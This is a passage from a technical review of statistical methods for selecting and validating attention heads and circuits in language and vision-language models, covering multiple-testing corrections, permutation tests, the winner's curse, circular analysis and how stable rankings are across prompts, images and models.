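Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never selects fewer heads. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Xue and colleagues used it to test which of 20 letter positions had changed their influence on a model's answers over repeated games, and only the last position passed. With 1,152 heads, Holm's method improves very little on Bonferroni unless hundreds pass, because after ten passes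 the divisor has fallen only to 1,142.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate instead. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which uses it to compare models, sets out the rule: sort the p-values and compare the $j$-th smallest with

$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the researcher will accept. The researcher finds the largest $j$ that meets the condition and selects that head and all those with smaller p-values. The table applies both methods to ten heads, with the familywise error rate and $q$ both set at 0.05.

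| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Both |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | Neither |
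| 8 | 0.210 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without correction, seven heads would pass. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.005 for every head, selects two. Holm selects three and stops at the fourth. Benjamini–Hochberg selects six. The fifth head misses its own limit but is included because its p-value is smaller than that of the sixth, which passes.

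Bonferroni or Holm is appropriate for a claim about one named head, since a single false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a researcher who wants a list of candidates for a masking experiment, where a few wrong entries do little harm. If it selects 50 of 1,152 heads, the lowest-ranked of them needs a z-statistic of only about 2.9. The 5% false discovery rate is an average for the whole list, so it does not apply to a handful of heads the researcher later picks from it.

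The method also filters out nothing when a list contains only significant results. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied it to 30 headline results, and all 30 survived. The paper calls this a weak check because so many of the p-values are small, and relies more on the Holm and Bonferroni corrections it applied within each group of tests. The check could hardly have failed, because the limit for the largest p-value equals $q$. If every p-value is already below 0.05, the whole list passes at $q = 0.05$.

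No correction for multiple testing helps if the null hypothesis doesn't match the question. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) measured how much each of the 1,600 heads in Qwen3-14B contributes to the model's choice of diagnosis codes for hospital patients. At positions in ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code and the target was a random letter, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% still identified 309 heads as having a positive effect and 282 as having a negative one. These heads affect the model's output almost everywhere, so their effects were real but unrelated to diagnosis. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at such positions before ranking. Testing one half of these positions against the other then gave no discoveries, which is the correct result when both halves are of the same kind. It therefore supports the calibration of the test more than the choice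 of baseline.

Requiring a minimum effect size can matter more than correcting for multiple tests. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) followed heads in video-generating models through training and tested each for a turning point in how narrowly it attends to particular frames. In four training runs with 448 or 588 heads each, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction alone kept between 226 and 496 heads, at least half the heads in each run. Ha and colleagues also required concentration to rise by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left between 16 and 75 heads. They don't regard their p-values as calibrated, and they attribute the small number selected to the size requirement.

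### Dependence between heads

Heads in the same model are not independent. They process the same inputs, so an unusual photograph can shift hundreds of scores at once. Heads in the same layer receive the same vectors, and later layers build on the output of earlier ones.

Dependence between heads doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. If all 1,152 heads rose and fell together, 95% of studies would have no false positives and 5% would have 1,152, which still averages 58. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary, because 1,152 identical heads are effectively one test. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) explains the same problem with neighbouring points in brain scans.

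Benjamini–Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence by dividing each p-value threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 7.6 for 1,152 heads. When Ha and colleagues switched to it, their four selections of 16, 23, 75 and 26 heads shrank to 12, 14, 33 and 20.

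A permutation test on the maximum score uses the actual dependence in the data instead of assuming the worst. Suppose each photograph shows a dog and a tree. The researcher asks the model about the dog and then about the tree, and records every head's attention mass on the dog both times. The test then runs as follows:

1. For each head, subtract the mass under the tree question from the mass under the dog question in every photograph. Divide the mean difference by its standard error to get the head's test statistic $T_h$.
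2. For each photograph, swap the two questions' labels with probability one half. A swap reverses the sign of the difference in all 1,152 heads together.
3. Recompute all 1,152 statistics and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of $B$ times, for example 999, to get the maxima $T^{(1)}_{\max}, \dots, T^{(B)}_{\max}$.
5. Compare each head's original statistic with these maxima:

$$p_h = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\max}^{(b)} \ge T_h\}}{B + 1}$$

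Selecting every head with $p_h$ of at most 0.05 keeps the familywise error rate at 5%. Each swap applies to all heads at once, so the shuffled data preserve the correlations between heads. Stronger correlations tend to lower the maxima, which makes real effects easier to detect.

The 1 in the numerator prevents a p-value of exactly zero, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes for its own permutation test. It also makes the smallest possible p-value $1/(B+1)$, which matters if the researcher computes a separate permutation p-value for each head and then applies Bonferroni. With 9,999 shuffles, that minimum is 0.0001, more than twice the Bonferroni limit of 0.000043, so no head could pass. The researcher would need at least 23,039 shuffles. The test on the maximum needs no further correction and works with 999 shuffles.

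The labels must be exchangeable, meaning that if no head responds to the question, swapping the labels would leave the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. This fails if the dog question is always longer than the tree question. It also fails if several photographs show the same scene and the researcher swaps their labels separately. Swapping the labels of all photographs of a scene together avoids this second problem. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found the same mistake, treating related measurements as independent, in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in another 36%.

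Shuffling tokens is harder to justify. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) shuffles one row of a head's attention weights among the tokens to test whether the head attends to the words of a prefix. The test excludes attention to the first token, which is a known attention sink, and the current token's attention to itself. But if a head attends more to recent tokens, or to full stops, its weights are not exchangeable even if they don't depend on the prefix's meaning. The study uses the test to rank layers for steering, where such an error matters less than in a claim about a particular head.

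In Aamir and Bin Adil's search for heads that predict capitulation, the test on the maximum set a higher threshold for the model with less data. They scanned 336 heads in each of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but had only 17 usable questions for the smaller model and 61 for the larger. A head needed an AUROC of 0.742 in the smaller model and 0.678 in the larger. The best head in the smaller model narrowly failed with a score that also rounds to 0.742, although that score would have looked impressive on its own.

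Aamir and Bin Adil had also committed in advance to the individual thresholds, which rise with the spread of each head's shuffled scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best head scored 0.840, which passed the corrected threshold of 0.821 but failed its individual threshold of 0.924. A threshold for one head should not be higher than a threshold for the best of 784, but it was for 150 heads. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy-tailed distributions. Shuffled scores far below 0.5 would have the same effect, because they widen a head's standard deviation without raising any maximum. They kept the verdict from their original plan, reported the alternative beside it, and advised others to drop the individual threshold.

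### The winner's curse

Corrections limit how often a researcher selects a head with no real effect, but they don't make the selected head's score accurate. Suppose all 1,152 heads have a true attention mass of 0.10 on the target and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of 1,152 independent normal values is on average 3.28 standard errors above the mean, so the best head appears to have a mass of about 0.166. Its expected score on new photographs is still 0.10.

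This is the winner's curse. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the best head would run from 0.127 to 0.205 and exclude the true value. The top 100 heads would also be overestimated, averaging about 0.136 in the original data and 0.10 in the new data.

The size of the error depends on how the noise compares with the real differences between heads. Four times as many photographs would halve the standard error and lower the highest observed score to 0.133. If the true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.10, the best head would score about 0.218 at first and about 0.182 on new data, so most of its lead would be real. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that the bias is worst when many candidates are nearly tied for first place. A score of 0.50 needs almost no adjustment when no other head exceeds 0.15.

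A similar error can create an apparent change between two conditions. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then see the low group seem to rise. Even if a new prompt had no effect, the 100 lowest of the identical heads would rise from an average of 0.064 under the old prompt to 0.10 under the new one, and the 100 highest would fall from 0.136 to 0.10. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the new prompt redistributes attention among heads.

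### Circular analysis

Neuroscientists argued for a long time about this problem, because a brain scan measures activity at around 100,000 points, called voxels, and researchers usually study only a few of them closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. The usual cause is "double dipping", or selecting part of a data set and then using the same data to measure that part. They examined all 134 functional brain scan studies that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42%. Another 14% gave too little information to judge.

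One of their demonstrations shows the danger of splitting the data too late. They used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between any two conditions, then divided the scans into halves, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier seemed to identify both the kind of object a person was viewing and the task they were doing with more than 90% accuracy. It did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data, while accuracy for the object stayed significant at about 75%.

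In another demonstration, the selected region was truly active, and the selection was properly corrected for multiple tests. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, then tested whether it responded more to A than to B. Although the true difference was zero, 20 of 100 simulations gave a significant result at the 5% level, four times as many as expected.

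A study of attention heads is circular if it selects heads by how much they attend to a dog when the question is about the dog, then uses the same photographs to show that those heads attend to the dog more under that question than under another. The permutation test on Balogh's four top-ranked heads had the same flaw.

Selecting heads on a different quantity from the one being tested helps only under certain conditions. A researcher might choose heads by their total attention to the dog under both questions and then test the difference between the questions. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show that this is biased if one condition has more data than the other. If the dog question has nine times as many photographs as the tree question, the chance error in a head's mean has nine times the variance under the tree question. Selecting heads with a high total therefore favours those that scored too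 high by chance under the tree question, so the test underestimates the difference.

Researchers disagree about how harmful circular estimates are. In the 2010 discussion, the statistician Thomas Nichols argued that circularity causes few false positives if the selection included a valid correction, although biased effect sizes are common. The psychologist Edward Vul called circular estimates meaningless for inference because nobody can tell how inflated they are. A circular analysis with a proper correction can show that some attention head responds to the question, but the same data cannot establish how strongly it responds.

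### Separate data, and corrections for selection

The simplest remedy is to select heads on discovery data and measure them on confirmation data. Each step then has a smaller sample. If the standard error with 1,000 photographs is 0.02, it is 0.028 with 500. But the confirmation step tests far fewer heads. Testing all 1,152 heads on all the photographs with a Bonferroni correction requires an estimated excess over the baseline of about 0.08 for significance. Choosing ten heads on one half and testing them on the other requires about 0.07, so the split loses no sensitivity for heads that make the shortlist. The main risk is that a good head misses the shortlist because the discovery half was small. Extra photographs are also much cheaper for a researcher studying a model than extra scans are for a neuroscientist.

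Xue and colleagues provide a good example of selecting and measuring heads on separate data. They gave language models letters one at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They split the conversations into odd- and even-numbered halves, and in each half they ranked the heads of five recorded layers by attention to the letters. They kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention, then measured those heads only on the other half. This let them include every conversation in the results without measuring any set of heads on the conversations used to select it.

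In the experiment with repeated games, it was right to split the data by conversation, because each conversation contained ten games and earlier games stayed in the model's context. Splitting by game would have left related data on both sides. The procedure selected 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model, and Xue and colleagues kept them fixed from the first game to the last. They also measured attention across all the heads in the recorded layers. The share that went to the current game's letters fell from 4.45% in the first three games to 3.79% in the last three, so this decline cannot come from the choice of heads.

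Xue and colleagues state that their confidence intervals treat the selected heads as fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which heads a new sample would select. They also compared direct answers with answers after reasoning, but selected the heads using only trials with reasoning, which could favour heads that are more active in those trials. They compared how attention was distributed over the letters rather than its total amount, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

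What counts as new data depends on the scope of the claim. In the 2010 discussion, Nichols argued that two scans of the same people are not independent evidence about people in general. By the same reasoning, new photographs can confirm that a head in one model is selective for a target, but confirming a claim about a type of model requires other models or training runs.

Selective inference uses all the data without splitting it and adjusts the confidence interval for the selection. The simplest version makes every head's interval wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 1,152 intervals contain their true values. For the best of the identical heads, the interval would run from about 0.084 to 0.248 and contain the true value of 0.10. However, this interval is twice as wide as the ordinary one, even when one head is far ahead of the rest.

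Another approach calculates the interval from the distribution of scores given that this head came first. It usually assumes normally distributed errors, and Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that one standard form of the interval has infinite expected width. Their method, the zoom correction, corrects mainly for the heads that could plausibly have won. Its interval is nearly as wide as the simultaneous one when there are many close competitors, and approaches the ordinary interval as the winner's lead grows. The method allows any dependence between heads but needs a reliable bound on the error of each score.

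### Undisclosed choices

A correction for the number of heads doesn't account for analyses the researcher tried and dropped. Five cut-offs, three layer ranges and four scores make 60 possible analyses, and if there is no real effect, three of them will be significant at the 5% level on average. The analyses overlap, so significant results tend to occur together, but reporting only the best of the 60 still gives a false positive rate much higher than 5%.

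This can happen without any intention to mislead. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. It calls the amount a result changes under different reasonable choices the "vibration of the effect". Publishing the results for every cut-off, as Deng and Yang did for their six, lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

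A permutation test can account for the choice of cut-off and score by repeating that choice in every shuffle. *Borrowed Geometry* did this for its four important heads with high text-copying scores. The p-value rose from 0.0013 to 0.0037 when each shuffle could use the best of three cut-offs, and to 0.0133 when it could also use the best of three scores.

The test still doesn't account for the exclusion of a fifth head, which the masking experiments had also identified as important but which ranks only 114th of 192 on the copying score. Counting four successes out of five gives a p-value of 0.006 at the original cut-off, the top 38. If the three scores are unrelated, there is about a 0.05 chance that at least four of five random heads fall in the top 50, the loosest of the three cut-offs, on at least one score. The result is therefore borderline once all the reported choices are counted.

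### Exploration followed by confirmation

Researchers don't need to correct an exploratory ranking if they will test the top heads on separate data. The ranking only has to produce good candidates, and a strict correction may discard real heads for no benefit. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept any amount of exploration on the discovery data, without a significance test, as long as the researcher does not alternate between exploring and confirming on the same held-out data. Kang and colleagues worked this way when they identified localization heads, ranking the heads without p-values and then testing the top three on other photographs.

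Confirmation requires a fixed selection rule. Ha and colleagues wrote their selection criteria after seeing the results for a 760-million-parameter model, so they describe those results as development of the rule. They then applied the unchanged rule to a 1.03-billion-parameter model, where it again selected a minority of the heads. This confirms that few heads become strongly concentrated during training, but not that any particular head does, because they selected heads anew in each model.

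A researcher who tests ten selected heads on confirmation data still needs to correct for ten tests and should report the heads that fail. If three fail and the researcher adjusts the score and selects again, the confirmation photographs have become discovery data, because their results influenced the new selection. The next confirmation then needs new photographs.

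## How rankings change across prompts, images and scoring rules

Confirmation data guard against selecting heads that scored high by chance, but they usually resemble the discovery data. A researcher who selects heads using one question about comic strips, then confirms them using the same question about other comic strips, learns little about other questions. To find out whether the same heads would rank highest with another question, other pictures or another scoring rule, the researcher has to compare whole rankings.

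### Counting shared heads

The simplest comparison counts the heads that appear in both top-K sets. Some overlap arises by chance. If a model has $N$ heads and two researchers each pick $K$ of them at random, every head in one set has a probability of $K/N$ of being in the other, so the expected overlap is

$$E[O] = K \cdot \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, that is 8.7 shared heads when $K$ is 100, 0.35 when $K$ is 20 and 0.09 when $K$ is 10.

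Many studies report the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads in either set. For two sets of equal size,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{O}{2K - O}$$

The index also works for sets of different sizes, but it looks low if read as the percentage of shared heads. Two top-100 sets with 50 heads in common have a Jaccard index of 0.33. The index also doesn't correct for chance. A simple correction is $(O - K^2/N)/(K - K^2/N)$, which is 0 for the overlap expected at random and 1 for identical sets.

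### Three selection rules on the same model

Gandikota and Bau counted the shared heads when they applied the rules for gaze heads, image heads and localization heads to Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Sets compared | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 100 | Jaccard index, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and image heads | 0 | 43 | 0.274 |
| Gaze and localization heads | 1 | 26 | 0.149 |
| Image and localization heads | 0 | 33 | 0.198 |
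| All three | 0 | 13 | 0.062 |
| Two random sets | 0.09 | 8.7 | 0.045 |

The top-10 sets overlap no more than random sets might. Among three random sets of 10, the probability that at least one pair shares a head is about 23%. The top-100 sets clearly overlap more than random ones. Two random sets of 100 would share 8.7 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7, so even the smallest observed pairwise overlap, 26, is more than six standard deviations above chance. All three top-100 sets have 13 heads in common, compared with an average of 0.75 for three random sets.

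Random heads from the whole model are a weak comparison, though, because heads that attend to images tend to sit in the same layers. If two sets have $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, which contains $n_\ell$ heads in total, the chance overlap given those layers is

$$E[O] = \sum_{\ell} \frac{a_\ell \, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

Gaze heads lie mostly in layers 20 to 28, which contain 288 heads. If two top-100 sets were spread evenly over those nine layers, they would share about 35 heads by chance. The overlaps of 26 to 43 heads could therefore mean only that the three rules select heads from similar layers. The per-layer counts of the three sets would show whether this explains the overlaps.

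Even so, the three names refer to mostly different heads. Part of the difference may come from how Gandikota and Bau adapted the localization rule.

### Twelve versions of one score

Since the three rules differ in many ways at once, their overlap can't show which difference matters. Kadir and Sonntag kept the rule fixed and varied its ingredients. In every case they ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by average attention mass on a target panel in a strip of six. They varied three things:

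- the question, which was either ordinal (what is happening in the panel at a given position) or referring ("Find the truck.");
- the token positions whose attention they read, which were the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer;
- the images, which were comic panels or COCO photographs.

This makes 12 settings (2 × 3 × 2). The options come from two published methods. The method for finding gaze heads uses the ordinal question, the last token and comics, while Park and colleagues' method for finding visual retrieval heads uses the referring question and either the question or the answer tokens. The calculation is reproducible. On the same comics, Kadir and Sonntag's code for the gaze score picked the same 100 heads as an independent implementation.

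Sampling noise changed few of the top 100 heads. Across 200 random splits of each corpus's 400 strips into halves, the top-100 sets from the two halves shared 96 to 99 heads. In comparisons between settings, using 200 strips for each, a median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100 when the corpus changed, 55 when the question changed and 49 when the token positions changed. After correction for chance, these medians are 0.82, 0.51 and 0.44.

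The pattern is more specific than the medians show. The table gives the average number of shared heads for each change except the change of corpus. It omits the ordinal question read from answer tokens, which Kadir and Sonntag did not include in this analysis.

| What changes | What stays the same | Comics | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal to referring question | Last token | 35.2 | 36.5 |
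| Ordinal to referring question | Question tokens | 78.8 | 72.8 |
| Last token to question tokens | Ordinal question | 39.6 | 35.8 |
| Last token to question tokens | Referring question | 45.5 | 46.6 |
| Last token to answer tokens | Referring question | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| Question tokens to answer tokens | Referring question | 79.1 | 69.8 |

None of the four values for a change of question is near the median of 55. Changing the question alters the rankings a great deal at the last token but much less at the question tokens. Question tokens and answer tokens give fairly similar rankings, and the last token's ranking differs from both. Most of the instability in these experiments therefore involves the last token, which both the gaze score and the localization rule use.

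One possible reason is that a referring question, when attention is measured from the last token, mainly picks out heads that attend to images in general. The sets chosen this way share 61 to 63 heads with the 100 that attend most to image tokens in unrelated pictures, compared with 38 to 48 for the question-token sets. However, Kadir and Sonntag also measured general image attention from the last token, which could explain some of the closer match.

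Changing the corpus had a small effect, but the model saw six panels in a row with both the comics and the photographs. The median of 84 shows that the ranking holds when the content of the panels changes. It is little evidence of how the heads would rank on a single photograph in which objects overlap and have no borders.

### Smaller sets and other models

In a separate comparison, Kadir and Sonntag used 200 strips of COCO photographs to rank the heads under each combination of question and token position. They then counted how many of the top 20 heads in each ranking also appear in the set that each published method produces from its own data.

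| Question and token position | Shared with gaze set | Shared with retrieval set (question tokens) | Shared with retrieval set (answer tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, last token | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| Ordinal, question tokens | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Ordinal, answer tokens | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Referring, last token | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Referring, question tokens | 2 | 13 | 5 |

When the question and token position stay the same, ranking heads on photographs recovers 19 of the 20 heads in the gaze set. Changing only the position reduces the overlap to 7, and changing only the question reduces it to 5. The retrieval sets are less distinct. The answer-token retrieval set was defined using the referring question read from answer tokens. That same combination recovers 13 of the set's heads, while the ordinal question read from question tokens recovers 14. Differences of one or two heads probably mean little here,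 because each count comes from a single run and Kadir and Sonntag did not measure the split-half overlap for these top-20 sets.

A ranking that is stable at one set size may not be stable at another. For the referring question, with attention read from question tokens, comics and photographs give the same top head, but the overlap falls to about a third for sets of three to eight heads. It levels off at 80–85% from about 40 heads onwards. Anyone who plans to use three heads, as Kang and colleagues did to locate objects, needs the overlap for the top three, because a figure for the top 100 could be far too optimistic.

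The results also vary between models. On seven others, the top-100 sets for gaze heads and question-token retrieval heads share between 25 and 86 heads. Much of the overlap at the upper end could be due to chance, since a random draw of 100 heads shared up to 78 with the retrieval set. By the $K^2/N$ formula, an expected overlap of 78 implies a pool of about 128 heads, so a top-100 set would contain most of them. If the overlap of 86 came from such a model, the chance-corrected value would be 0.36, lower than the median of 0.44 for a change of token position in Qwen3-VL-8B. Top-100 sets are comparable across models only if the models have similar numbers of heads, so a fixed percentage would be a better choice.

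### Stable averages and unstable single prompts

The overlap of 96 to 99 between halves of the data comes from averages over 200 strips. Rankings from single images could agree much less, because averaging removes most of the variation between images.

Suppose a head's score on one prompt is the sum of a stable value for that head and noise that differs from prompt to prompt. The reliability of a single prompt, $r_1$, is the share of the variance between heads that comes from the stable values. It equals the expected correlation between the head scores from two separate prompts. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a test becomes when they add questions, gives the reliability of a mean over $n$ prompts:

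$$r_n = \frac{n\,r_1}{1 + (n-1)\,r_1}$$

If $r_1$ is 0.2, the noise has four times the variance of the stable values. Averaging over 200 prompts divides the noise variance by 200 and raises the reliability to $40/40.8$, or 0.98. If the scores of 1,152 heads are also normally distributed, the top-100 sets from two single prompts would share about 16 heads, while those from two separate groups of 200 prompts would share about 86.

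Kadir and Sonntag's overlap is higher than 86, which suggests that their single strips are more reliable than in this example. Solving the formula for $r_1$ gives

$$r_1 = \frac{r_n}{n - (n-1)\,r_n}$$

For two halves to share 96 heads, their scores would have to correlate at about 0.9986 if normally distributed and about 0.9955 if exponentially distributed. These correlations imply a single-strip reliability of roughly 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Both estimates assume that noise is equally large in every head. If heads near the cut-off vary less from strip to strip than the strongest heads do, the true reliability could be lower. Kadir and Sonntag calculated scores for each strip but reported overlaps only for groups of 200, so measuring single-strip reliability directly would take little extra work.

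Kang and colleagues found that choosing new localization heads for each image lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This is indirect evidence that head rankings depend on the image, and it suggests that the best heads for one image are often not the best in general.

The mean also hides how a head's scores vary across prompts. A head that scores 0.40 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same mean as a head that scores 0.20 on every prompt. If the first head's high scores all come from one type of question, the variation is not noise. Reporting how often each head ranks in the top K on a single prompt, as Kang and colleagues' selection frequency does, would help to distinguish the two heads.

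### Head sets from single questions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) selected heads separately for each question. They studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which an example leads a language model to write out its reasoning before the answer. They used 32 arithmetic word problems and the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They scored heads using activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another, rather than attention weights.

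For each problem, they ran the model once with an example that reasoned step by step and once with an example that gave only the answer. They copied one head's output at one token of the written reasoning into the answer-only run, just before the answer. They then measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the reasoning run. After repeating this for every head and token, they averaged the results by part of speech, kept the three best heads for each, and merged the lists.

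Dura and colleagues compared two rules for selecting heads on the same problem. One rule used the whole distribution of predictions and the other used the margin of the correct answer, and the sets they selected had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When they kept the margin rule but took the reasoning from a different problem, the index between the old and new sets was 0.44. When they replaced the real activations with random numbers, the index between the two rules' sets was only 0.075.

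The paper also lists the heads for each problem, and most of them change from one problem to the next, even among problems of the same kind. The four two-step division problems have sets of 11 to 14 heads. The six pairs of sets share 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 heads, an average of 3.7, and their mean Jaccard index is 0.18. Two random sets of that size, drawn from the model's 336 heads, would share about 0.4 heads on average, so the overlap is about eight times the chance level. Only one head, number 7 in layer 14, appears in all four sets. The four one-step division problems also share an average of 3.7 heads per pair, but no head appears in all four.

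Some of this variation comes from the method. Problems whose reasoning contains different parts of speech yield lists of different lengths, and Dura and colleagues describe the results for individual tokens as noisy. The figures show that a procedure can select heads far more consistently than chance and still produce a mostly different list for each question, but they don't carry over to attention scores in vision-language models.

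Other researchers have found similar variation in circuits, which are sets of components and connections that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that gradient-based importance scores, a common way to find circuits, varied widely across inputs. It also cites Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. In three language models, those circuits fell into families that matched the wording of the prompts. Some of the variation between prompts is therefore systematic, and an average over a mixture of wordings may describe none of the families well.

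### Different lists with the same function

Low overlap between the lists of heads from two conditions doesn't prove that the model works differently in each, because the lists may differ just as much when the researcher repeats the procedure under the same condition.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model receives a random sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and must continue the sequence. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four, which gave five conditions. For each condition, they drew three fresh data sets and used each to extract a circuit from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

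The table gives the average Jaccard index between the connections of two circuits. The last column is the approximate value for two random sets of the same size.

| Model | Same condition, fresh data | Different conditions | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
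| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Word frequency has a detectable but very small effect on circuits in all five models. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different conditions have an index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits for the same condition. Without the same-condition figures in the first column, a researcher might conclude from the 0.366 that the model handles rare and common words with largely different components.

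Adding the connections found in only one band to those found in all conditions also raised accuracy on the other conditions, by 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits look specialised but don't compute different things. They attribute the variation to redundancy. If several connections can do the same job, a small change in the data can determine which one the method keeps.

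The index compares connections rather than heads, so two circuits could use the same heads and still have a low index. Still, repeated extractions gave an index of 0.39 to 0.80 with 1,050 examples per circuit, whereas Kadir and Sonntag's attention rankings from 200 strips gave 0.92 to 0.98. More data do not ensure a repeatable list if the selection method depends on a long series of close decisions.

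### Heads that recur

There is also good evidence that some components keep their place across inputs. In the copying task, 57% to 82% of the connections found in all five conditions also appeared in all three repetitions, compared with 1% to 2% of those found in a single condition. The shared connections included nearly all of the known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous token and others use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Connections found in only one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely.

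Heads can also recur across tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of this. Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. They extracted only one circuit per task, so noise could account for part of the difference between the two circuits. Dutta and colleagues studied step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B and found that the heads identified for one subtask were enough to keep more than 90% of the accuracy on the others.

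The lists of heads in the arithmetic study vary, but some heads recur. Over all 32 problems, Dura and colleagues' methods selected between 89 and 99 different heads, while unrelated sets of 13 heads would cover about 240. Head 10 of layer 14 was selected often under every rule that used real activations. The frequent selection of layer 14 as a whole is weaker evidence, because it was also the most frequent layer when they injected random numbers. Its heads may simply be sensitive to any disturbance.

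A head that attends to the same region of every picture keeps its rank, so recurrence in the rankings does not by itself establish specialisation. Evidence of a universal role must show that the head's attention follows its target as the target changes, on each kind of input.

### Reporting repeatability and generality

Repeatability is the agreement between rankings from different samples of the same kind of data. Generality is the agreement between rankings from different kinds of data, such as new questions or a new image layout. A simple model separates them. Let the score of head $h$ on image $i$ with question type $q$ be

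$$M_{hqi} = \mu_h + c_{hq} + e_{hqi}$$

where $\mu_h$ is the head's general level, $c_{hq}$ is its particular response to that type of question, and $e_{hqi}$ is noise from the individual image. More images reduce the noise but leave $c_{hq}$ unchanged. Suppose the three terms have variances of 1, 1 and 3 across heads. The table shows the expected correlation between two sets of average scores.

| Question types | Images per type | New images, same question types | New images, new question types |
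|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last three designs use 200 prompts each and are equally repeatable, but they differ greatly in how well their rankings generalise. A ranking based on one question type cannot correlate above 0.50 with rankings from other question types, however many images the researcher adds.

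To report repeatability, a researcher can split the images into random halves, rank the heads in each, and give the overlap at the set size the study uses. All questions about one image belong in the same half, because otherwise the halves share data. To report generality, the researcher changes one part of the setup at a time, keeps the number of images the same as in the halves, and measures the overlap again. Dividing the second overlap by the first shows how much of the disagreement is due to the change. Kadir and Sonntag found median ratios of 0.86 for the corpus, 0.56 for the question and 0.50 for the token positions. In the copying task, the same ratio, computed from Jaccard indices, is between 0.95 and 0.97 for the word bands, so they matter little.

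Ranking heads by gaze score on two halves of the comics data gives top-100 lists that share about 98 heads, compared with 8.7 expected by chance. Of the top 100 heads on comics, 81 stay in the top 100 when photographs replace the comics, 40 when attention is read from the question tokens, and 35 when the question names an object instead of a position.

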